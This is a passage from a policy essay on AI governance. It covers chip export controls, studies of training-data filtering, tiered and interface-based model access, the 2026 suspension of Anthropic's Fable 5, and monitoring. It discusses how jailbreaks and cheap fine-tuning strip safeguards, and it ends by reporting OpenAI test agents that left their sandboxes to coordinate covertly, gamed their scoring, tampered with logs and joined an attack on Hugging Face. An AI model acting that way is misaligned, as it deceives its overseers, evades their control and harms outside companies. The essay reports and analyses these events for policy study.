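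The controls appear to have constrained Chinese developers less than Washington had hoped. When the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, many saw it as a major step towards closing the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and that American companies may not sell to China. The claim needs independent confirmation. If he is right, the controls failed to stop four of China's leading developers from using these chips. It would also mean that those developers still needed American chips after four years of controls, so withholding them could still hurt the developers if the policy were enforced.

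Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built without the controls, so the quality of their models alone can't show how much effect the controls have had. A strong model may mean that chips don't matter much, or that its developer got enough of them.

The controls have also changed the Chinese chip industry. Li says domestic chipmakers now have the whole Chinese market, which once bought mostly from Nvidia. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model in 2027 mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Triolo thinks supply could begin to catch up that year, because Chinese companies have had four years to develop substitutes for the chipmaking tools they lost. Software is slowing the change, because other large Chinese companies still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, for most of their training, and switching means rewriting and testing a lot of code.

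Critics see this as a foreseeable result of using the leverage, because a buyer has reason to make a product itself when the supplier demands too much. Nvidia's former chief executive repeatedly argued that the United States would gain from selling China more chips. In the January 2026 rule, Washington offered to consider H200 sales, but Nvidia still appeared shut out of the Chinese market ten months later, which is weak evidence for the critics' view that the loss is hard to reverse. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, accepts that controls can delay China's progress but argues that they can't secure lasting American leadership. He would combine narrower restrictions with steady investment in American innovation.

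Defenders of the controls can answer that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Its *Made in China 2025* plan, from 2015, already aimed at self-sufficiency in chips, so continued sales might have strengthened Chinese AI companies without persuading Beijing to abandon that goal. This reply is good on China's motive but weaker on its chipmakers' revenue, because the controls led China's best companies to buy worse domestic chips, which the government's ambition alone might not have done. Controls on chipmaking tools are easier to defend here than controls on chips, because they slow China's development of its own chips.

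Defenders of compute controls blame the leaks on poor enforcement. They cite a rule that was too late in dropping link speed as a criterion, a legal theory of renting that took three years to appear, and a Diffusion Rule that BIS never applied. They are partly right, but governments can't assume ideal enforcement when choosing a control, and some of these failures had persistent causes. Nvidia had a strong incentive to design chips just below the limits, host countries wanted the data centres, and different parts of the American government wanted different things from China.

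The remaining disagreement is about how much a delay is worth. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds (2026) contrast strict enforcement with a transactional approach, in which Washington uses the controls as a bargaining chip with China. They treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, as central to the debate. If that process is about to speed up, a country that starts a year behind could fall much further behind, and it would make sense to delay China now even if its chip industry is stronger in the 2030s as a result. If AI continues to improve at a steadier pace, the United States gets only a temporary advantage from that year, and Nvidia still ends up with a permanent competitor.

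## Data: filtering, withholding and reporting what models learn from

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, attribute much of data's weakness as a control to the fact that someone who obtains a dataset, unlike someone who smuggles a chip, can copy it for everyone who wants it. Copies cost almost nothing, and any number of developers can train on the same text at once. A dataset also fits on a few hard drives, so an inspector has no large building to look for.

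In Emerson's terms, developers want data badly but can usually get it elsewhere. They may not need a supplier at all, because a model can generate training data. Outsiders are unlikely to notice when this happens. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that synthetic data could eventually replace human writing as the main source of training data.

They still see an opening in scarcity. They cite an estimate that developers could run out of suitable public text between 2026 and 2032, and argue that governments could slow the growth of models by controlling access to data. This assumes that the need for data grows roughly in proportion to compute. The usual rule for spending compute efficiently implies slower growth. It calls for about 20 tokens per weight, so a model with ten times the weights needs ten times the tokens. Since training compute is about 6 × weights × tokens, it rises by:

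10 × 10 = 100 times

A hundredfold increase in compute therefore takes only ten times the data, which makes general text a weaker brake on scaling than they suggest.

### Four kinds of data

The usual pessimism about controlling data is most justified for the open web. A website can block the programs that collect its pages, but others may already have copies, and thousands of other sites contain similar information.

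Licensed and private collections are easier to withhold. Shutterstock and Getty Images sell access to pictures under contract, and a hospital can keep its patient records to itself. The holder's leverage depends on whether developers can get similar data elsewhere. A developer that one picture library turns away can go to another, but few organisations hold twenty years of scans from the same patients. The leverage also applies only to future supply, because a seller can't take back what a model has already learned.

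Developers also pay specialists to write difficult problems with reliable answers, and buy training environments, which are programs that set a model tasks and score its attempts. An environment might imitate an online shop where the model has to process a refund. Vendors know who their customers are and can refuse to sell to them. A refusal would hinder a small developer more than a rich one, which could hire its own experts and would lose mainly time and money.

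Data on narrow, dangerous topics comes closest to being a resource that makes others depend on whoever holds it. If a laboratory discovers which mutations help a virus spread between mammals, few other documents will contain that finding. A model might predict the mutations, but somebody would still have to run the experiment to check. The laboratory can decide who sees the result until it publishes, after which the data is as hard to control as anything else on the web.

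### Five proposed mechanisms

Hausenloy and colleagues recommend five mechanisms, which suit different kinds of data. One of these, the canary token, is meant for the open web. A data producer hides a unique string of characters in a hazardous document and registers it with a regulator, which privately tells developers to exclude any text containing it. If a model can later complete the string, its developer probably trained it on the document. Canary tokens help careful developers avoid hazardous material but do little against a hostile developer, who could delete the strings or search for them to find the most dangerous documents.

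Know-your-customer rules would require data vendors to verify and record who buys large or sensitive datasets, as banks do with account holders. Developers can currently buy huge collections in private deals that outsiders can't trace. The rules would make those deals traceable, but they wouldn't cover data that developers collect or generate themselves.

Under mandatory reporting, developers above some threshold would disclose their datasets to a government auditor, as would the vendors. In Hood's terms this is a detector, and its value depends on what the auditor can do with the files. Suppose one document in a million is dangerous and the auditor reads 10,000 at random. The chance of finding even one is:

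1 − (1 − 10^−6)^10,000 ≈ 0.01, or 1 per cent

The auditor would have to run a search over the whole dataset, so a written description of it would not be enough.

Dataset security means guarding training data, and the programs that generate synthetic data, as carefully as a model's weights, because a thief could use the data or the programs to train a similar model. Developers already have a commercial reason to protect both. However, users can sometimes extract training text from a finished model by prompting it, and Hausenloy and colleagues know of few defences against this.

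The remaining mechanism is mandatory filtering, in which a government agency sets criteria for harmful material, developers remove that material before training, and auditors check the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high cost, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as the difficulties.

Hausenloy and colleagues would begin with canary tokens, then add reporting and customer checks, and require filtering and security only if necessary. That order keeps early costs low, but it leaves filtering until last, even though filtering has the best experimental evidence that it changes what a model can do.

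### Training models to be ignorant

Much of that evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, the text was filtered to remove "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts that relate to biological weapons but are harmless enough to study openly.

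The filter first checked documents for terms, such as "pathogen", that another language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of the main training documents had too few of these terms to be flagged. The stricter version discarded all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents meant for the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much compute as training.

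Filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. On multiple-choice questions, the filter worked less well than circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics. Multiple-choice scores can mislead, though, because a model that always picked the longest answer would get 46 per cent on the original four-option test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filter had no noticeable effect on general knowledge, reading or common sense.

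To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biothreat text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biothreats. Companies routinely adapt open-weight models for their own purposes, so they could remove a weaker safeguard by accident.

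Even so, 305 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the original training text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the filter with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get, since the biothreat documents they used belonged to a set of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make.

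Supplying the information in the prompt defeated the filter more easily. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models each one with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Models with circuit breaking often failed even when given the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

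O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage can read it without a model. This is a good reply when the danger lies in a single fact, but a weaker one when a novice has the papers and needs help understanding and combining them.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because models learn a precise scientific fact from a few documents, but don't need such precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

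### Later experiments

Three studies from 2026 support the main finding and clarify its limits. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as models grew, and the token-filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

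These models are all small. By the formula for training compute, the ones in *Deep Ignorance* took about:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP

This is roughly 1/440 of the European threshold. A frontier model may be better at inferring a missing fact from the science left in its training data, but none of these experiments tested that.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical text they had removed. They then counted how much fine-tuning an attacker needed before the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. For a model with about a billion weights, this took 2.09 million tokens, against 0.10 million with filtering alone. The twentyfold improvement is real, but the attack remains tiny:

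6 × (1.03 × 10^9) × (2.09 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP

A chip running at 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second would finish in about half a minute. The model stayed worse at medical test questions for longer than that, so this figure somewhat understates the protection.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models with up to 3 billion weights. These models predict missing parts of a protein, and biologists use them to estimate the effects of mutations. After the removal, the models, especially the larger ones, got worse at viral proteins but stayed about as good at others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all the lost performance for at most $80 of computing, though larger models cost more.

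That attack was cheap partly because the sequences are public. An attacker who had to spend $200,000 on data would pay 2,500 times as much for the data as for the chips. This ratio is very rough, because the two figures come from different kinds of model and the larger one includes the cost of tests. Still, it suggests that a government could raise the attacker's costs by restricting access to data. Filtering means the attacker needs the missing data, but the attacker depends on others for it only if they can withhold it. Filtering and withholding may each be necessary to keep rare knowledge out of open-weight models, and neither looks sufficient alone.

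### Tiered access to biological data

In 2026, *Securing dual-use pathogen data of concern*, by Doni Bloomfield and colleagues, proposed tiered access to pathogen data, with stricter conditions for more dangerous data. Most biological data would stay open to everyone. Scientists who wanted more sensitive data might have to prove their identity and explain their project. For the most dangerous data, they might have to send their program to a secure computer, which would return the analysis but not release the data.

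Maiwald and colleagues found some support for drawing such tiers narrowly. Removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans cut the dataset by 0.11 per cent, while removing all viral proteins and their close relatives cut it by 4.8 per cent. In models with 650 million weights, the narrow filter had about 63 per cent of the broad filter's effect on how well the models predicted viral proteins. The models also learned little about a missing family of viruses from the families that remained, so withholding one family's data could limit what a model learns about it.

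But most of the effect came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Filtering hardly changed the models' estimates of what mutations do in the influenza family. The tests also measure predictive accuracy, and nobody has yet worked out how much losing accuracy lowers the risk of a biological weapon.

Developers have already tried voluntarily excluding public data from training. The makers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Another team later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of the abilities its makers had hoped to prevent. Those genomes are already public, so access tiers would be most useful for results that scientists have not yet published. Journals, research funders and foreign databases would all have to accept less openness, because one open copy would make the restrictions ineffective.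 Vaccine researchers would also face delays.

Tiered access could also apply to a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train its model without dangerous knowledge, put that knowledge in a separate database, and let the model consult it only for trusted users. This would rely on the model's ability to use text it is given, which is a weakness in an open-weight model. The company would have to keep control of both the model and the database.

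### What existing law can compel

Current law on training data helps copyright holders more than people worried about weapons. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the official template, from July 2025, developers list their main datasets, and large companies also list the 10% of internet domains from which they collected the most content. A newspaper can use the summary to discover that a developer copied its site, but a safety auditor can't use it to find out whether a model was trained on a particular virology paper. The summary requirement also doesn't oblige developers to remove any data.

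Copyright law can make developers pay and, in some cases, delete files. In June 2025 an American federal judge ruled that Anthropic had made fair use of books it bought and scanned for training, but not of pirated copies it kept in a permanent library. Anthropic settled by agreeing to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy its models. The case gives developers a strong reason to record where their data came from, but copyright owners usually want payment, and their interests may differ from the public's interest in safety. Copyright protects a scientific paper's wording but not its facts, so a developer could lawfully restate a dangerous finding in different words.

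Privacy law gives governments more control over the model itself. European regulators can order a company to stop processing personal data or to erase it, and in 2023 an order from Italy's regulator led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT there for about a month. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete facial-recognition models as well as the data, because the company had misled users about how it used their pictures. Deleting a model is a strong remedy, but privacy law applies only to personal data and so does not cover data such as the genome of a virus. Hausenloy and colleagues want governments to extend restrictions of this kind to data that could produce unsafe models, which would take new legislation.

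### Judging a model by its data

In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) would make data central to regulation for a different reason. They argue that a model's risk depends mainly on where people use it, and that the best guide to its suitability is how well its training data fits that use. A model trained on English-language records from North American hospitals may make serious mistakes in a rural African clinic, regardless of how much compute its training took. Fine-tuning can only partly correct this.

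One proposal is to give models ratings similar to the age ratings on video games. Developers would disclose which subjects their data covers, where it came from, how recent it is and how the model scores on measures of bias. An industry body or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, would then rate the model for particular uses, and auditors would check the ratings. A hospital choosing diagnostic software would find such a rating far more useful than a count of the operations used to train it.

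Frazier and Reddie's test is less useful for a general-purpose model, because there is no single purpose to judge the data against. They accept that compute can be a rough guide to capability in cases such as designing biological systems, and that a compute threshold could trigger closer scrutiny of data. Their test is also poorly suited to misuse, because it is designed to find a poor fit between data and use. A poor fit harms a patient whom a model misdiagnoses, but an attacker benefits from a good fit. Regulators could still look for narrow dangerous data in a model meant for biology. Hacking is harder to deal with this way, because the same code that helps a model learn to repair security flaws also helps it find and exploit them.

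## Model access: interfaces, weights and who may use them

If a developer can't filter out a dangerous ability such as hacking, it can still decide who uses the finished model and for which tasks. Toby Shevlane called this structured access in a 2022 paper of that name. People use the model through an interface that the developer controls and never receive the weights. Shevlane wanted the interface to prevent harmful uses and to stop people from altering or copying the model to escape the restrictions.

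Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) places AI releases on a scale instead of sorting them into "open" and "closed". At one end, only the developer's staff use the model. The next levels are gradual release to chosen groups, a hosted application and an API. Further along, anyone can download the weights, and at the far end the developer also publishes the training data and code. If something goes wrong, the developer can tighten access again at any level up to the API, but not after people have downloaded the weights.

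### What an interface lets its owner do

The owner of an interface can identify its customers, limit what each may do, refuse particular requests, and withdraw the model. In 2026 developers used these powers to sell models widely while restricting the models' most dangerous abilities to a few users. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

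Anthropic gave the two levels of access separate names. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June, share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also share one model but have different safeguards.

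Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for signs of a cyberattack. If a classifier blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them is still likely to reach only harmless material. This also blocks requests from honest programmers, many of whom complained that the safeguards were too broad.

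A trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards is called a jailbreak, and Anthropic doubts that any developer can prevent all of them. Suppose a jailbreak works once in a hundred tries, and each try is independent of the others. An attacker who can try 100 times will probably succeed:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

If the developer closes an account after five blocked requests, the attacker's chance falls to about 5 per cent:

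1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.05

But an attacker who opens 20 accounts gets the 100 tries back. Refusing requests therefore works much better if the developer can tell when several accounts belong to one person. Keeping records also helps. Anthropic required customers to let it retain their Fable data for 30 days so it could study and stop jailbreaks.

A developer that publishes the weights gives up all these powers. Someone with a private copy can try the same request ten thousand times, and the developer has no account to close. The classifiers are separate programs, so the user can leave them out. Refusals trained into the model are only a little harder to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that training on a few dozen examples can remove them within minutes. The developer can still attach licence terms, but an attacker will ignore them.

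### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic then switched off Fable 5, which had been available for three days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the Commerce Department had given no details of its security concern.

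The government had restricted access only for foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order was triggered by a report from Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed this on to officials. Anthropic then tested other models and reported that many weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order kept foreigners from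 capabilities they could easily get elsewhere.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Three days after the order, Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost all the public information was second-hand, much of it from parties with a stake. He also mentioned a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. If that was the main worry, Anthropic's tests of other models don't address it.

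The legal authority was also doubtful. The department relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these provisions against every foreign person.

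The Commerce Department had not previously treated access through an API as an export. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had taken the view that neither remote software nor rented computing counted as one. One Anthropic customer, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. The rule on foreigners inside the country has a longer history, but officials had mostly avoided applying it to new technologies. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI controls in the Biden administration, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that they worried about the effect on American business.

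The two sides negotiated a settlement. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked routine coding work more often. The company promised the government expanded early access to important new models, computing power for government tests, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

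The order probably won concessions from Anthropic, although the company had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and might have agreed to some of them anyway. There is much less reason to think the order stopped any attacks. It also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders for whom Anthropic had reserved it, and the first of them waited two weeks to get it back.

### Export law and the weights themselves

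The US government had already tried a more conventional control. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) added some model weights to the list of goods that need an export licence. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, the rule would have applied to closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Companies based in 18 countries, including the United States, could have moved such weights among those countries if they kept them in secure facilities. Officials would have refused applications from companies based elsewhere by default.

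The rule also covered some models that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled American chips. It exempted published weights, in line with the agency's general policy on published technology. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one.

That last exemption was sensible, because there is little point in forbidding a company to export a model worse than one anyone can download. But it meant that anyone, including Chinese developers, could have ended American restrictions on a closed model by releasing a stronger one for download.

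On 19 November 2026 the government formally removed the category for model weights, along with most of the rest of the unenforced rule, as Morrison Foerster notes. But it kept the method it had used against Anthropic. WilmerHale points out that the new rule lets the government tell individual companies that they need a licence to export specified items. A developer can't plan for a private letter the way it can for a published threshold, which it can read in advance.

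### Theft and distillation

An export licence won't stop a thief. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes for each weight, takes up:

(4 × 10^11) × 2 = 8 × 10^11 bytes, or 800 gigabytes

Over a connection that carries one gigabit a second, the file would take less than two hours to copy. But a developer can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights, because text answers are tiny in comparison. A 1,000-token answer takes about 4 kilobytes, so 8 million answers a day come to only 32 gigabytes. If the developer set the limit there and a thief secretly used 1 per cent of it, the theft would take:

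800 ÷ 0.32 = 2,500 days, or nearly seven years

Such a limit does not stop an employee who walks out with a hard drive, or an attacker who gains control of the limit itself. The lack of confirmed cases up to the end of 2025 is weak evidence that no thefts have occurred, because a competent thief would try to leave no trace. The thief would also have good reasons not to share the file, so theft may spread a model less widely than publication does, while giving it to the kind of state or criminal group that the developer most wanted to exclude.

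Distillation doesn't require a break-in, only a large number of answers. Suppose a customer collects a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the developer charges $25 per million tokens:

10^6 × 1,000 = 10^9 tokens

1,000 × $25 = $25,000

The customer still needs a reasonably good model to start from, but $25,000 is very little compared with the cost of developing a leading system from scratch. If the customer spreads the work over 1,000 accounts, it asks only 1,000 questions from each, which looks like ordinary business use. A limit on each account won't stop this unless the developer can link the accounts.

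The interface offers some protection, because the new model learns only from the answers it gets. If the classifiers block requests for help with cyberattacks, the training data won't include answers to those requests. The new model may still pick up general programming and reasoning skills, which are also useful to an attacker.

American officials describe distillation as theft. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China in April 2026 of copying American developers' work on an "industrial scale". In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of it. But by mid-November it had not punished any of them, according to *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report published by NDTV.

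The accusations don't establish how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. If it has contributed a lot, American developers could widen their lead by checking customers more strictly, but otherwise stricter checks would mostly inconvenience customers.

### How long a restriction lasts

A rival can also match a closed model through its own research and publish the weights. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

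The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates somewhat longer lags, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In May 2026, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it found GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. These estimates use different tests, so some disagreement is expected.

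Individual releases can come sooner. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. K3 beat Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard. That doesn't mean K3 is as good as Fable 5 at cyberattacks, but it is a reason not to treat four months as a guaranteed minimum.

Suppose a developer gives a new model to trusted defenders and keeps it from everyone else for a year. If an equivalent becomes downloadable after four months, attackers have it from then on. The restriction buys only the shorter of the two periods:

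time gained = min(12 months, 4 months) = 4 months

For the remaining eight months, the restriction mainly affects the developer's own customers.

Whether four months is worth having depends on what defenders do with them. Suppose the model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and each month defenders repair a quarter of those that remain. By the time attackers get an equivalent model, the number left is:

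after 4 months: 1,000 × 0.75^4 ≈ 316

after 7 months: 1,000 × 0.75^7 ≈ 133

Without a head start, attackers could have used all 1,000 flaws, so even a short restriction would remove about two-thirds of them in this example. If defenders lost access for the first two weeks, as the Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 in June, about 365 flaws would remain instead of 316.

The real figures could be much better or worse, since many organisations install repairs slowly. The calculation also measures time from when defenders get the model. A developer that shares the model with defenders before its public launch gains extra time, because rivals can't copy it through the public interface until then.

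Delay is less useful against biological weapons. A software company can patch millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine usually takes much longer than four months to develop, test and distribute. A developer worried about biological misuse would need either a much longer delay or a restriction that rivals also adopted.

### American options on Chinese models

The United States can't order Moonshot or DeepSeek to keep its weights private. Export law isn't an easy substitute, because a file that a Chinese company publishes in China isn't a US export. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The clearest candidate is a compute control: restricting the supply of chips before the model is trained.

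Restrictions on what Americans may publish or download could also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing scheme should include protections for speech anyway.

Chinese models have become popular because they are cheap and good enough for many tasks. In mid-2026 they handled about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to many models. That overstates their share of all AI use, since OpenRouter doesn't count what customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Their users include well-known American companies. Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, and the makers of Cursor, a programming tool, built one of their models on a version of Kimi. Even a US government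 website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

In November 2026 Reuters reported that the Treasury and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support. Two House committee chairmen had already sent letters to several companies, including Airbnb, as part of an inquiry.

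A disclosure requirement might influence a company that worries about its reputation. It can't affect an attacker, who has no reason to comply, and it doesn't apply to users abroad. So it makes sense as a way to reduce American companies' reliance on China, but hardly as a control on misuse.

How much a company relies on the supplier of an open-weight model depends on how it uses the model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of giving the weights away and selling products around them, which creates dependence. A company that buys Chinese cloud services and support along with the model is exposed, but one that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines is much less so, because nobody can take the file back. It depends on the supplier mainly for the next version, and could switch to another model then.

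By that standard, customers depend more on American interfaces. At the G7 summit in June, French President Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. Emerson would have expected this reaction. Each time Washington suspends a model, foreign customers have more reason to choose one it can't suspend.

### Whether restricting open weights reduces safety

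Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models can make the world less safe if people have no supervised alternative. He expects them to turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation, where overseers see less of what they do. Many countries can't solve this by training their own models. According to research he cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, and only 30 countries have public cloud regions with GPUs. For the rest, a downloaded model may be the only one they can run without sending their data abroad.

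Gomes also doubts that keeping weights private solves the problem of altered models. Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model with ten harmful examples, using the company's own fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. Gomes would rather build safeguards into the hardware, so that chips could prove what they were running, and let weights circulate.

The evidence that people move elsewhere when access is restricted is uneven. Chip smuggling shows that determined buyers get round a restriction, but that is evidence about chips, not models. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using public AI tools their employers had banned. Most such tools run through an interface, so the survey supports the general point that bans drive use out of sight but doesn't show what happens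 when a government restricts open weights.

Restricting open-weight models can't make their use on private computers any less visible, because that use is already out of sight. The argument about lost visibility applies better to restrictions on hosted models. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, any customer who switched to a downloaded Chinese model moved from an interface with logs and classifiers to a computer that had neither.

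The fine-tuning experiment also supports controlling access through interfaces more than Gomes acknowledges. OpenAI could inspect the ten examples, block similar ones and close the account, whereas Meta can't do any of this to someone who has downloaded Llama. His own solution depends on chips that few people have yet, and the millions of chips already in use would still run any model without providing any proof.

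Gomes makes a stronger case about restrictions that only one country adopts. If American developers stop publishing weights while Chinese developers continue, users who need a downloadable model will choose a Chinese one, and the American government will lose its influence over how the models they use are made. An American developer could at least have filtered dangerous material from the training data, a safeguard that survives publication better than trained refusals do.

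A reasonable test is to compare a planned release with the models people can already download. If the new model is no more dangerous than those, publishing its weights adds little risk and is useful to researchers and small countries. But if it is well ahead of them, attackers get the new ability at once, and defenders lose months they could have used to prepare. A developer that has misjudged a model can't take back its weights after publishing them, but it can always publish a closed model's weights later.

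## Monitoring: records, inspections and evaluators inside the firms

A developer that keeps its model's weights private also keeps the records of what the model does. Outsiders can read those records only if the developer shares them or a law gives outsiders the right to demand them. People use "monitoring" for four arrangements, which differ in who gets to look and what they can do afterwards.

| Who watches | What they see | What they can do about it |
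|---|---|---|
| Developer, watching its users | Requests, answers and account details | Refuse requests, close accounts |
| Developer, watching its own models | The models' actions and written reasoning, where it logs them | Stop a run, remove permissions, delay a release |
| Outside evaluators, examining a developer | Whatever the developer agrees to show them | Advise the developer, publish what the agreement allows |
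| Public authorities, examining a developer | Whatever the law lets them demand | Fine the developer, order changes, restrict sales, sue |

In Hood's terms, a developer has both a detector and an effector, while an outside evaluator's only effector is publication.

Developers can respond within seconds to what users do, as Anthropic does with its classifiers. But this monitoring covers only people who use the interface. It did not help in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents attacked another company with no customer involved.

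### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tested its agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents instead communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on all the exercises. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. According to the August report by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models.

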